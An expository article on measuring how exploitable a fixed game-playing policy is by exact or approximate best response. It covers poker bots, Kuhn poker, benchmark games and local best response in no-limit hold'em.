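# Estimating how exploitable a fixed policy is by approximate best response

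## What exploitability measures, and why a search gives only a lower bound

The exploitability of a game-playing policy is how much worse it does than perfect play when it meets the opponent best suited to beating it. Researchers use it to measure the worst-case performance of programs that play two-player games such as poker, chess and Go. A tournament measures how a program fares against whichever rivals happened to enter, and its results can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out that such cycles leave it unclear which program is best. Exploitability, by contrast, depends only on the program and the rules of the game. Computing it means finding the opponent that does best against the program, which nobody can do in a game as large as Go, so researchers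 search for a strong opponent and report how much it wins.

### Perfect play in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") gives the probability of each legal move in every situation where a player may have to act. Chess players see the whole position, but poker players hold private cards, so many different deals look identical to the player whose turn it is, and a policy has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Players also lack information when they move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

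This is why good policies for such games often randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. Every deterministic policy in the game is maximally exploitable, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

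The even mix is optimal in the sense that no other policy has a better worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game has a game value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Schmid (2021) shows in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are exactly those with the best worst case.

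Optimal play can lose on average. Kuhn poker is a toy game with three cards, a one-chip ante from each player and a single one-chip bet. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates that under perfect play, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A first player who loses that much to the strongest possible opponent has made no mistake, because acting first is a disadvantage in this game. Optimal play also doesn't necessarily take advantage of an opponent's errors. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability earns zero on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

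### Best response and exploitability

Call the fixed policy whose weakness is in question the target. Suppose it sits in seat 1 and plays $\pi_1$, and write $u_1(\pi_1, \tau_2)$ for its average payoff when seat 2 plays $\tau_2$. A best response, $b_2(\pi_1)$, is a policy for seat 2 that earns as much as possible against $\pi_1$. Since the game is zero-sum, it also leaves the target with as little as possible. With $v_1$ for the value of the game to seat 1, the target's exploitability in that seat is

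$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) = v_1 - u_1(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)).$$

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines exploitability from the adversary's side, as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value. This amount is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the target policy is optimal.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to calculate exploitability by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the target plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

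| Opponent's move | Wins | Loses | Average payoff to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% (against scissors) | 25% (against paper) | 0 |
| Paper | 50% (against rock) | 25% (against scissors) | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% (against paper) | 50% (against rock) | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, earning an average of 0.25 points per round. Because the game value is zero, this is also the target's exploitability. If a search tries only rock and scissors, the better of the two breaks even, so the estimated exploitability is 0 instead of 0.25.

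A best response must follow the rules of the game, so in poker it can't see the target's cards, but it is computed with full knowledge of the target's policy, including the probability of every action. Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary without that knowledge was unlikely to win the full exploitable amount from the poker programs they measured. Exploitability is therefore a poor predictor of how much a program will lose to ordinary opponents, who have to discover its weaknesses during play.

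### Two seats and a factor of two

The formula contains the game value, which for most large games nobody knows. Johanson and colleagues get around this by having the target play both seats, as poker players do when they alternate positions. What the game is worth to one seat it costs the other, so $v_1 + v_2 = 0$ and the unknown values cancel:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}{2} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 - u_1(\pi_1, b_2) - u_2(b_1, \pi_2)}{2} = \frac{u_2(\pi_1, b_2) + u_1(b_1, \pi_2)}{2}.$$

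The right-hand side is the average of what the two best responses win. For example, a timid Kuhn poker player who never bets and folds to every bet loses the one-chip ante every hand, from either seat, to an opponent who always bets. No opponent can win more. In the first seat, where perfect play loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, the timid player's exploitability is $-1/18 + 1 = 17/18$ of a chip. In the second seat, where perfect play earns 1/18, it is 19/18. The average is exactly 1 chip, and we can compute it without knowing the value of perfect play because the values for the two seats cancel.

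Another common measure, NashConv, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, without dividing by the number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is twice the exploitability. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction study built on an open library of games, converts between the two because some of the original papers reported one and some the other.

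A poker player who folds every hand illustrates the difference between summing losses over the two seats and averaging them. In two-player Texas hold'em, one player must put in a big blind before the cards are dealt and the other must put in half as much, and they swap roles after each hand. Always folding therefore loses 1 big blind per hand in one seat and 0.5 in the other. In the usual unit, thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), the sum is 1,500 and the average is 750. For limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, Johanson and colleagues list always-fold at 750, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) lists it at 1,500 under the heading NashConv.

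Papers use the word "exploitability" for both conventions, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the formula. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses it for the undivided sum, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses it for the average.

### Why every legal opponent gives a lower bound

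Suppose a search turns up some opponent $\tau_2$, good or bad. The best response earns the maximum over all policies for seat 2, and $\tau_2$ is one of those policies, so

$$u_2(\pi_1, \tau_2) \le u_2(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)).$$

The same holds in the other seat, so the expected winnings of any pair of opponents, one per seat, average to at most the target's exploitability. This lower bound is valid for any opponent that plays legally, whether it comes from a neural network, a rule of thumb or a lucky guess. Lisý and Bowling (2016) rely on this in their poker method, described in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

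The lower bound is guaranteed only if the opponent uses no information that the rules hide from it. An opponent that could see the target's cards might win more than any best response, so its winnings would not give a reliable lower bound on exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explicitly rule this out in *Approximate Exploitability*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper. Their search may use the target's policy, but it must consider all the hands the target could hold instead of looking at the real one.

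An opponent that loses to the target gives a valid but useless lower bound. Scissors earns −0.25 against the rock-heavy player above, which shows that the player's exploitability is at least −0.25, but we already know it is at least zero.

Lower bounds also can't reliably rank two targets by exploitability. Suppose the search that tries only rock and scissors is run on a second target, which plays paper 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. Scissors earns 0.1 against this target, which is its true exploitability, so the search returns the correct value. For the first target the search returns 0, although the true value is 0.25, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. Lisý and Bowling suggest that a program that does substantially better against their method is likely to be closer to equilibrium. That may well be right for the programs they had in mind, but it assumes that the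 method finds weaknesses about equally well in each program, which doesn't follow from the lower-bound argument.

### Searching for a best response as a single-agent problem

Finding a best response is a simpler kind of problem than finding an equilibrium, which requires solving for two players who are each adjusting to the other. The target of a best response never adjusts, so its moves can be treated as random events with fixed probabilities. Against the rock-heavy player, for example, rock, paper and scissors score 0, 0.25 and −0.25 on average, and the opponent only has to discover that paper scores highest.

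Longer games work the same way. Let $s$ be the current state of the game, $a$ the opponent's move and $a'$ the target's. If the rules lead from $s$ to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a, a')$, then the opponent faces

$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a').$$

Because the target's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the transition probabilities. The opponent then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in an uncertain environment, and Garrido-Merchán proves that its optimal policy is exactly a best response. If the target has internal memory that the opponent can't observe, the problem becomes partially observable, which is harder but still involves a single decision-maker. Private cards have a similar effect.

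Reinforcement learning methods, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, can therefore be used to build an exploiter, meaning a policy made to beat one particular target. The exploiter doesn't need to randomise. Mixing several moves earns the average of what they earn separately, and an average can't exceed its largest member, so there is always a deterministic best response. That response may do badly against other opponents. For example, always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player, but it loses every round to a player who always chooses scissors.

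All of this requires the target policy to stay fixed. If the target learns between games, the transition probabilities change, and so does the problem the exploiter is trying to solve. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, assume a fixed target and argue that this matches the common case in which developers deploy a trained model without changing its weights.

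### How an estimate can miss

An estimate can differ from the true exploitability because the search ended too early, the researcher restricted the moves the search could use, or the exploiter played too few games.

In a large game, a search normally stops before it finds the best response, either because the learning algorithm gets stuck on a mediocre policy or because the computing budget runs out while the exploiter is still improving. One precaution is to run several different searches and keep the strongest result, since the largest of several lower bounds is itself a lower bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns systems of many interacting agents, tests three exploiters against the same fixed population, each built by a different method with 50,000 practice runs, and reports the best result. The paper still calls this result a lower bound, which is correct because all three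 methods can miss the same weakness.

Restricting the allowed moves makes a search cheaper, and can make it blind. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) writes full exploitability as the exploitability against a restricted set of strategies plus a gap that is never negative. For each seat the gap is

$$\delta = \max_{\text{all strategies}} u \;-\; \max_{\text{allowed strategies}} u \;\ge\; 0.$$

For the search that tried only rock and scissors, the gap is $0.25 - 0$, the entire exploitability. A search can miss all of the exploitability in poker too. Lisý and Bowling describe the best response to a player who calls every bet, whatever the cards, when each side has 200 big blinds to wager. It is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens on half the hands. The bettor wins three quarters of them and loses one quarter,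 for an average profit of $\tfrac12 \times (\tfrac34 - \tfrac14) \times 200 = 50$ big blinds per hand. An opponent who may only fold or call can at best break even.

Restricting the moves a search can use lowers the best result that any search could reach, but it can improve the result of a weak search by removing moves it would have misused. If the estimate rises when the researcher shortens the list of moves, that is fairly good evidence that the earlier search was far from a best response.

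Playing too few games is a different kind of error because it can make the estimate too high. The lower bound applies to expected winnings, but an experiment measures an average over a limited number of games, so the measured average is a lower bound only to within its confidence interval. Suppose an opponent plays paper against the rock-heavy target for 100 rounds. The true average is 0.25 per round, but about 95% of such experiments would give a result between 0.09 and 0.41. After 10,000 rounds, the margin shrinks to about plus or minus 0.016. Against a perfect player, about one in forty 100-round experiments would show a profit above 0.16 per round, even though there is nothing to exploit.

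Picking the best of several exploiters makes this worse, since the one with the highest average was probably also lucky. Choosing the exploiter on one set of games and scoring it on a fresh set removes the bias from selection.

Poker results are especially noisy because they depend so heavily on the deal. Lisý and Bowling reduced the noise by playing duplicate matches and by scoring each line of play by its expected result over every hand the target might have held, instead of only the hand it did hold. Together these narrowed their confidence intervals by roughly 20%, so the same precision takes about a third fewer games.

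### When the exploitability is total

In poker, an exploiter can win a little or a lot, and exploitability reflects how much, but in chess or Go it often can't separate a strong policy from a weak one. A strong chess program that always makes the same move in the same position might have one sequence of moves that beats it as White and another that beats it as Black. An opponent who knows both sequences wins every game, so by the formula the program is exactly as exploitable as one that resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues use this comparison to argue that exploitability alone doesn't capture how strong an agent is. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win.

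Wang and colleagues assume that their target Go program has weak spots, because perfect play is infeasible in so complex a game. They didn't know how hard the weak spots would be to find, so they report the computing time their exploiters use, in training and during play, alongside the win rate. If win rate were the only measure, anyone could "exploit" a Go program by training a better player for longer.

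## Exact worst-case calculation, from limit poker in 2011 to current benchmark games

A computer can find a best response exactly if the game is small enough for it to visit every state. The states form a tree, with the start of the game at the root, a branch for every move or deal of the cards, and a known payoff at the end of each path. The computer works back from the payoffs to the root, picking the exploiter's best move wherever the exploiter acts.

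Private cards complicate the choice of the best action because the exploiter must act the same way in all the states it cannot tell apart, which together form an information set. To compare actions in an information set, the calculation weights each state by its reach probability, the chance that the deal and the target's earlier moves lead to it.

Take Kuhn poker, the three-card game with one-chip antes and a one-chip bet. Suppose the exploiter sits in the second seat with the queen and the target has just bet. The target is equally likely to have been dealt the king or the jack. If it always bets the king and bets the jack half the time, the reach probabilities are 1/2 for the king and 1/4 for the jack. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, while folding loses one chip either way:

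$$\text{call: } \tfrac14(2) + \tfrac12(-2) = -\tfrac12, \qquad \text{fold: } \tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac12(-1) = -\tfrac34.$$

The best response therefore calls with the queen, and the calculation passes −1/2 back up the tree. Where the target or the dealer acts, the calculation adds the branch values, because the reach probabilities already account for how likely each branch is. The total at the root is what the best response earns from that seat, and a second pass calculates the total for the other seat.

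### Why limit hold'em was out of reach

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages: three cards (the flop), then one, then another. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. Johanson and colleagues report that the two-player limit game has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states. A computer that examined three billion states per second would need about ten years to examine them all.

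Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, later arrived at a lower figure, $3.16 \times 10^{17}$. Nearly all of that total comes from multiplying the number of ways to deal all the cards, about $5.6 \times 10^{13}$, by the 5,670 betting sequences that lead to a decision in the last round. Even at this size, one pass would take more than three years.

Before 2011, nobody knew the worst-case loss of any serious entrant in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research groups had been playing their programs against each other since 2006.

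### Four accelerations

Johanson and colleagues cut the calculation down to about a day without making it approximate.

Johanson and colleagues' main idea is to avoid repeated work. The target can't see the exploiter's cards, so after a given sequence of bets and shared cards it behaves the same way whether the exploiter holds two aces or a seven and a two. The ordinary tree walk still looks up the target's probabilities again for each hand the exploiter could hold. Johanson and colleagues instead walk a smaller tree of public states, each of which contains everything that both players know.

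At each public state, the calculation takes a list of the target's reach probabilities, one for each of up to 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and returns a list of values, one for each pair the exploiter might hold. When the exploiter acts, the calculation chooses the best action separately for each pair. This reorders the same arithmetic so that one set of lookups serves every pair the exploiter could hold. Lookups were slow because a policy could take up many gigabytes on disk, and the authors estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

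The second speedup applies when a hand ends. With five shared cards on the table, each player could have any of 1,081 two-card holdings, so comparing every holding with every other takes more than a million steps. Because a showdown depends only on which holding ranks higher, the calculation can instead sort the holdings by strength and move up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the target's holding is weaker, equal or stronger. The work then grows with the number of holdings rather than with its square.

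The two players can't hold the same card, so for each of the exploiter's pairs, the calculation subtracts the target's pairs that contain either card. It then adds back the pair that contains both, because it subtracted that pair twice. In hold'em the whole procedure ran 7.7 times faster than the direct comparison.

Third, suits are often interchangeable. Before the flop, the ace and king of hearts are worth as much as the ace and king of spades, so the 1,326 starting pairs fall into 169 kinds. The calculation evaluates one representative of each kind and weights the result by the number of equivalents, which shrinks the public tree by a factor of 21.5. The result is exact only if the target policy plays equivalent cards identically.

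Finally, separate processors can work on separate parts of the tree. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and there are 1,755 distinct flops once equivalent suits are merged, which makes 12,285 independent subgames for each of the two seats. Each subgame took about four and a half minutes, so all 24,570 take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

The method requires the target's complete policy, so Johanson and colleagues could measure the competition programs only with the cooperation of the people who wrote them.

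### The 2010 competition programs

For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 mbb/h, one who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/h, and one who always raises is exploitable for 3,698 mbb/h. A common rule of thumb among human professionals is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

The table compares each program's exploitability with its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition.

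| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four of the six challengers lost less than 10 mbb/h to Rockhopper, yet their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h. Rockhopper itself was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program.

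A loss in a match is also a lower bound on the loser's exploitability, and the table shows how loose such bounds can be. Hyperborean.IRO lost only about 3 mbb/h to Rockhopper, although its exploitability is 135 mbb/h. Littlerock did worst in direct play, losing 125 mbb/h to PULPO in the extended results of Johanson's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, but even that loss is less than a third of its true exploitability.

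PULPO won the bankroll event, which ranks programs by their total winnings against the whole field. The other programs tried to approximate an equilibrium, but PULPO played without randomising and accepted a bad worst case to win more from weak opponents. When Johanson repeated the measurements for the 2012 competition, however, the least exploitable program tested was Slumbot, at 91 mbb/h, which had won both events.

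Matches against humans were no better at revealing the worst case. The University of Alberta's Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008 by switching between five strategies. Johanson and colleagues found that each strategy was exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/h, which Johanson's thesis calls "shockingly exploitable by human standards". Even Hyperborean.IRO was exploitable for 135 mbb/h, more than two and a half times the professional's target. Johanson and colleagues' caveat about opponents who lack the complete policy applies to this figure too.

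### Improving in the wrong game

To build most of these programs, developers approximately solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar cards, and used the resulting policy in real hold'em. The usual solving method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), repeatedly plays the game against itself and adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. As CFR runs, the policy's exploitability within the abstraction approaches zero.

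Johanson and colleagues measured the policies at successive stages of this process, using two abstractions of equal size. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, while exploitability within the abstraction kept falling. Someone measuring only the abstract game would therefore have seen steady improvement and no reason to stop. The authors compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data.

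Their measurements also showed that, in limit hold'em, finer abstractions of the same type consistently produced less exploitable policies. Researchers had earlier found cases in a very small poker game where a finer abstraction produced a much more exploitable policy, but those cases were a poor guide to the full-size game.

Once exact measurement was practical, the Alberta group built it into training. Its CFR-BR method trains a policy inside an abstraction against an opponent that plays a best response in the full game. In the abstraction used for the group's 2011 entry, ordinary CFR had reached an exploitability of 104 mbb/h, and CFR-BR reached 37. A larger abstraction lowered this to 26.6, but Johanson concluded that the approach wouldn't get to 1 mbb/h, the group's target for calling the game solved.

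Cepheus, the program that solved heads-up limit hold'em, used a faster variant of CFR on the full game. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes the game as "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of the game, and "essentially" allows for a very small remaining exploitability. According to *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015), the computation used 4,800 processors for 68 days, or about 900 processor-years. That is more than 4,000 times the computation needed for one of the 2011 exploitability measurements.

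### Benchmark games for learned policies

Even so, 76 processor-days is too much for someone comparing learning algorithms, who may have thousands of policies to measure. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote exact calculations for five games that are much smaller than limit hold'em but still have millions of information sets.

One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and they take turns making higher claims about all four dice until someone challenges. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A player who tries an occupied cell has to pick another one under the classical rules, and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

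| Game | States | Information sets | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 s |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 s |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 s |

These times are for a 24-core machine. The reported time on ordinary hardware is under two minutes. OpenSpiel, the standard open library, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

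The speed comes from the sequence form, a compact way to represent a policy. Each player's policy becomes a vector, $x$ or $y$, with an entry for every sequence of that player's own moves. Each entry is the product of the probabilities with which the player makes those moves. Player 1's average payoff is then $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs and the chance probabilities. If player 2 is the target, $y$ is fixed, and $Ay$ contains all the information about player 2's policy that player 1 needs to compute a best response. A single backward pass through player 1's information sets, taking the best move at each, gives that response. This representation is roughly 1,000 times smaller than the game tree. The matrix is still too big to store, so the program generates its entries as needed, on several processors at once.

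Rudolph and colleagues used these calculations to test a widespread belief that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information. They compared three general-purpose policy gradient methods, which repeatedly shift a policy towards the moves that have earned more, with four algorithms that drew more heavily on game theory. For each algorithm, they tried 50 settings per game and ran each setting three times. They then ran the five best settings ten more times each, so that lucky early results wouldn't decide the comparison. Over the 7,000 runs, the specialised algorithms did not outperform the general-purpose ones.

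The whole experiment took about 345,000 processor-hours, or 39 processor-years. Measuring 7,000 policies in limit hold'em at the 2011 rate would take more than 1,400 processor-years. The authors caution that four of the five games resemble each other, that every run stopped at 10 million steps, and that other settings might have suited the specialised algorithms better.

They argue that the belief had survived partly because researchers relied on two poor forms of evidence. The first was exploitability in tiny games. Of the 24 earlier papers they list, 18 report exact values for Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game with 936 information sets. A learning program visits each of those sets many times, and doing well means getting the probabilities almost exactly right. In a large game it has to play sensibly in situations it has never encountered, which is a different skill. The second was head-to-head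 play in large games, where program A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Research groups also choose different opponents, which makes their results hard to compare.

Both habits persist. *BluffJAX* (2026), a library of hidden-information games, reports exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) use exact values where they can. Their learning algorithm, VRPO, lowers exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives in Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of the two board games. For no-limit hold'em, they instead report a match in which VRPO beat a version of Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/h over a million hands. That win is weak evidence of how exploitable Slumbot is, and it does not bound VRPO's exploitability.

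Computing an exact best response to a neural network policy requires first converting the policy to a table of probabilities. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes querying the network at every information set in the true game, including those it never reached in training, and then computing the best response to the resulting table. Researchers can also use exact values like these to check how close a trained exploiter comes to a true best response.

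Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, object that the newer games demand little exploration, whereas a player in a video game may need a long series of coordinated actions before anything strategic happens. They therefore take a small game such as Kuhn poker and make the player walk across a grid to carry out each move. The full game is long and hard to learn, but a policy for it reduces to an equivalent small-game policy, whose exploitability is easy to compute.

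### No-limit poker and Go

No such reduction exists for full no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to their remaining stack. Johanson (2013) counted about $1.4 \times 10^{51}$ states in the game used by the 2009 poker competition, which had blinds of \$1 and \$2 and stacks of \$400. In 2010 the competition moved to blinds of \$50 and \$100 with \$20,000 stacks. A stack was still worth 200 big blinds, but having far more possible bet sizes raised the count to $6.3 \times 10^{164}$ states. Merging equivalent suits leaves about $10^{160}$ information sets.

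The 2011 accelerations don't help much in no-limit poker, because they reduce the work of handling cards. Even ignoring the cards, about $10^{151}$ betting sequences lead to a decision in the last round, compared with 5,670 in the limit game. Many of these sequences probably differ in ways that matter little to strategy. Johanson doubts that a player gains much by distinguishing a \$99 bet from a \$101 bet when the stack is \$20,000. But an exact calculation can't assume that the target treats the two bets alike, because a program that responds badly to one odd bet size can be exploited through it.

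One way around the problem is to use a smaller game. Johanson proposed a no-limit game with 20 cards, two betting rounds and \$20 stacks, which has about $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ states. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) measures exploitability in cut-down versions called No-Limit Flop Hold'em and No-Limit Turn Hold'em. These results are exact, but they test a method of building programs, and a program for the full game may have weaknesses that cannot occur in the smaller one. Lisý and Bowling instead computed a lower bound on exploitability in the full game, using local best response, which looks only one action ahead.

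Lisý and Bowling describe no-limit hold'em as about as large as Go. Go has no hidden cards, and if the target always gives the same reply to the same position, only the exploiter's moves branch. Even then, there are too many lines of play to examine. The board has 361 points, so ten moves by the exploiter produce more than $10^{25}$ lines, and a game usually lasts well over a hundred moves. A strong Go program also runs a search before each reply, and an exact calculation would have to run that search at every position it visited.

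## Local best response in no-limit poker (2016)

Lisý and Bowling devised local best response (LBR) for no-limit hold'em. Because the game is so large, LBR does not compute a complete policy. It plays hands against the target and works out a response only to the situations that come up. Before each action, it calculates the probability that the target holds each possible pair of cards, estimates what each available action would earn, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Its average winnings are the estimate of the target's exploitability.

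### Working out what the target may hold

Poker players call the probability distribution over a player's possible hands that player's range. At the start of a hand, LBR knows its own two cards, so the target could hold any of the 1,225 pairs that the other 50 cards can form, all equally likely. Every action by the target then carries some information. If $r(h)$ is the current probability that the target holds the pair $h$, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that it would take action $a$ with that pair, Bayes' rule gives the new range:

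$$r'(h) = \frac{r(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_k r(k)\,\pi(a \mid k)}.$$

For example, suppose half the target's range is strong hands and half is weak ones, and the target bets 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability that it has a strong hand is $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)$, or 75%.

The pairs are few enough to list individually, so these probabilities are exact. Unlike the programs it was built to test, LBR doesn't have to merge similar hands. It also uses the actual pot size and bet sequence, whereas those programs often had to round to the nearest situation they covered.

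### Valuing a bet

Predicting what happens after an action is hard, so LBR crudely assumes that once it has acted and the target has had a chance to fold, both players will only check or call until the end of the hand. It can then calculate its chance of winning by comparing its hand with every hand in the target's range, for every way the remaining shared cards could be dealt.

Let $w$ be that chance, $P$ the number of chips in the pot, and $c$ the number LBR must add to stay in. Folding counts as zero, since the chips already in the pot are gone either way. Calling, or checking if $c$ is zero, is worth

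$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c.$$

A bet can also win the pot immediately. LBR adds up the probability that the target folds, $f = \sum_h r(h)\,\pi(\text{fold} \mid h)$, where the fold probabilities are those the target would use when facing this particular bet. It then recalculates its chance of winning against only the hands that stay in, which are usually stronger. With $w'$ for this new chance, a bet of $a$ chips on top of any call is worth

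$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

Suppose that all the shared cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips, LBR owes nothing, and its hand beats 40% of the target's range. Checking is worth $0.4 \times 100 = 40$ chips. Now suppose that the target would fold 80% of its hands to a bet of 100 and call only with the best 20%, all of which beat LBR's hand. The bet wins the pot 80% of the time and loses 100 chips the rest of the time:

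$$U(100) = 0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 60.$$

LBR therefore bets, although it will lose whenever the target calls. The bluff is profitable because the target folds the 40% of its range that LBR beats and another 40% that would have won. If the target folded only 60% of its hands, the same bet would be worth $60 - 40 = 20$ chips, and LBR would check.

LBR repeats the calculation for every bet size on a list the researcher chooses, and it folds if no action is worth more than zero. It uses the assumption that nobody will bet again only to compare the actions. At its next turn, it redoes the calculation and can bet.

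### Why the result is a lower bound

Real opponents do bet again, so LBR's estimates of its actions' values can be badly wrong. The bound is still valid because LBR has no access to the target's cards and so plays legally. Poor estimates only lead it to choose worse actions and win less, which makes the bound looser. Lisý and Bowling point out that the bound would also be valid for a version that looked further ahead or used a better estimate.

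LBR needs more access to the target than a normal opponent, who sees only the actions the target takes. It requires the probability of each action for every hand the target could hold, including how often each hand would fold to every bet on the list. With $n$ bet sizes, Lisý and Bowling calculate that this takes up to $1{,}326n + 1$ times as much computation as playing the hand normally. The factor is only about $n + 1$ for programs that solve the rest of the hand as they play, because one such solution covers all the possible hands at once.

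Some programs can't report exact probabilities because they choose at random how to interpret an unfamiliar bet. Lisý and Bowling query such a program repeatedly and average the answers, then query it again to determine the action it actually takes. Without this separate query, LBR would have some information about the action before the program took it.

LBR is harder to apply to language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against a strong poker program. They suspect that the models are highly exploitable because their play is so predictable, but they measured only direct play and left exploitability to future work. The most expensive model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, cost \$1,915, or about 38 cents per hand. Querying it about every possible holding for each of two bet sizes could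 multiply that by 2,653, to about \$1,000 per hand. Each query would also return only a single action, while LBR needs probabilities.

### Four competition programs

Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, plus Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also approached the developers of the 2016 winner, Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8, but the developers couldn't take part before the paper's deadline.

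All four programs played by solving a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction, and translating the solution to the real game. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) estimates that programs of this kind reduce the game's $10^{160}$ situations to about $10^{14}$.

In each test, the two sides played 50,000 deals twice, swapping seats the second time. Lisý and Bowling varied which bet sizes LBR considered and which of the four betting rounds it chose its own actions in. In the other rounds it always checked or called. The longest list had 56 sizes. It started at 5% of the pot and went up to about 95 times the pot, with each size 15% larger than the one before, and ended with all-in (betting every remaining chip).

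The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Bets LBR considers | Rounds in which it decides | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All four | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Pot-sized and all-in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Sizes in the program's abstraction | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
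| 56 sizes | All four | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

The highest entry in each column is the best estimate of that program's exploitability. The lowest of these is Act1's 3,302 mbb/h, and the bottom of its confidence interval is 3,180. Every program was therefore exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h, over four times the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand. Picking the highest result biases the estimate, but by far too little to change that conclusion.

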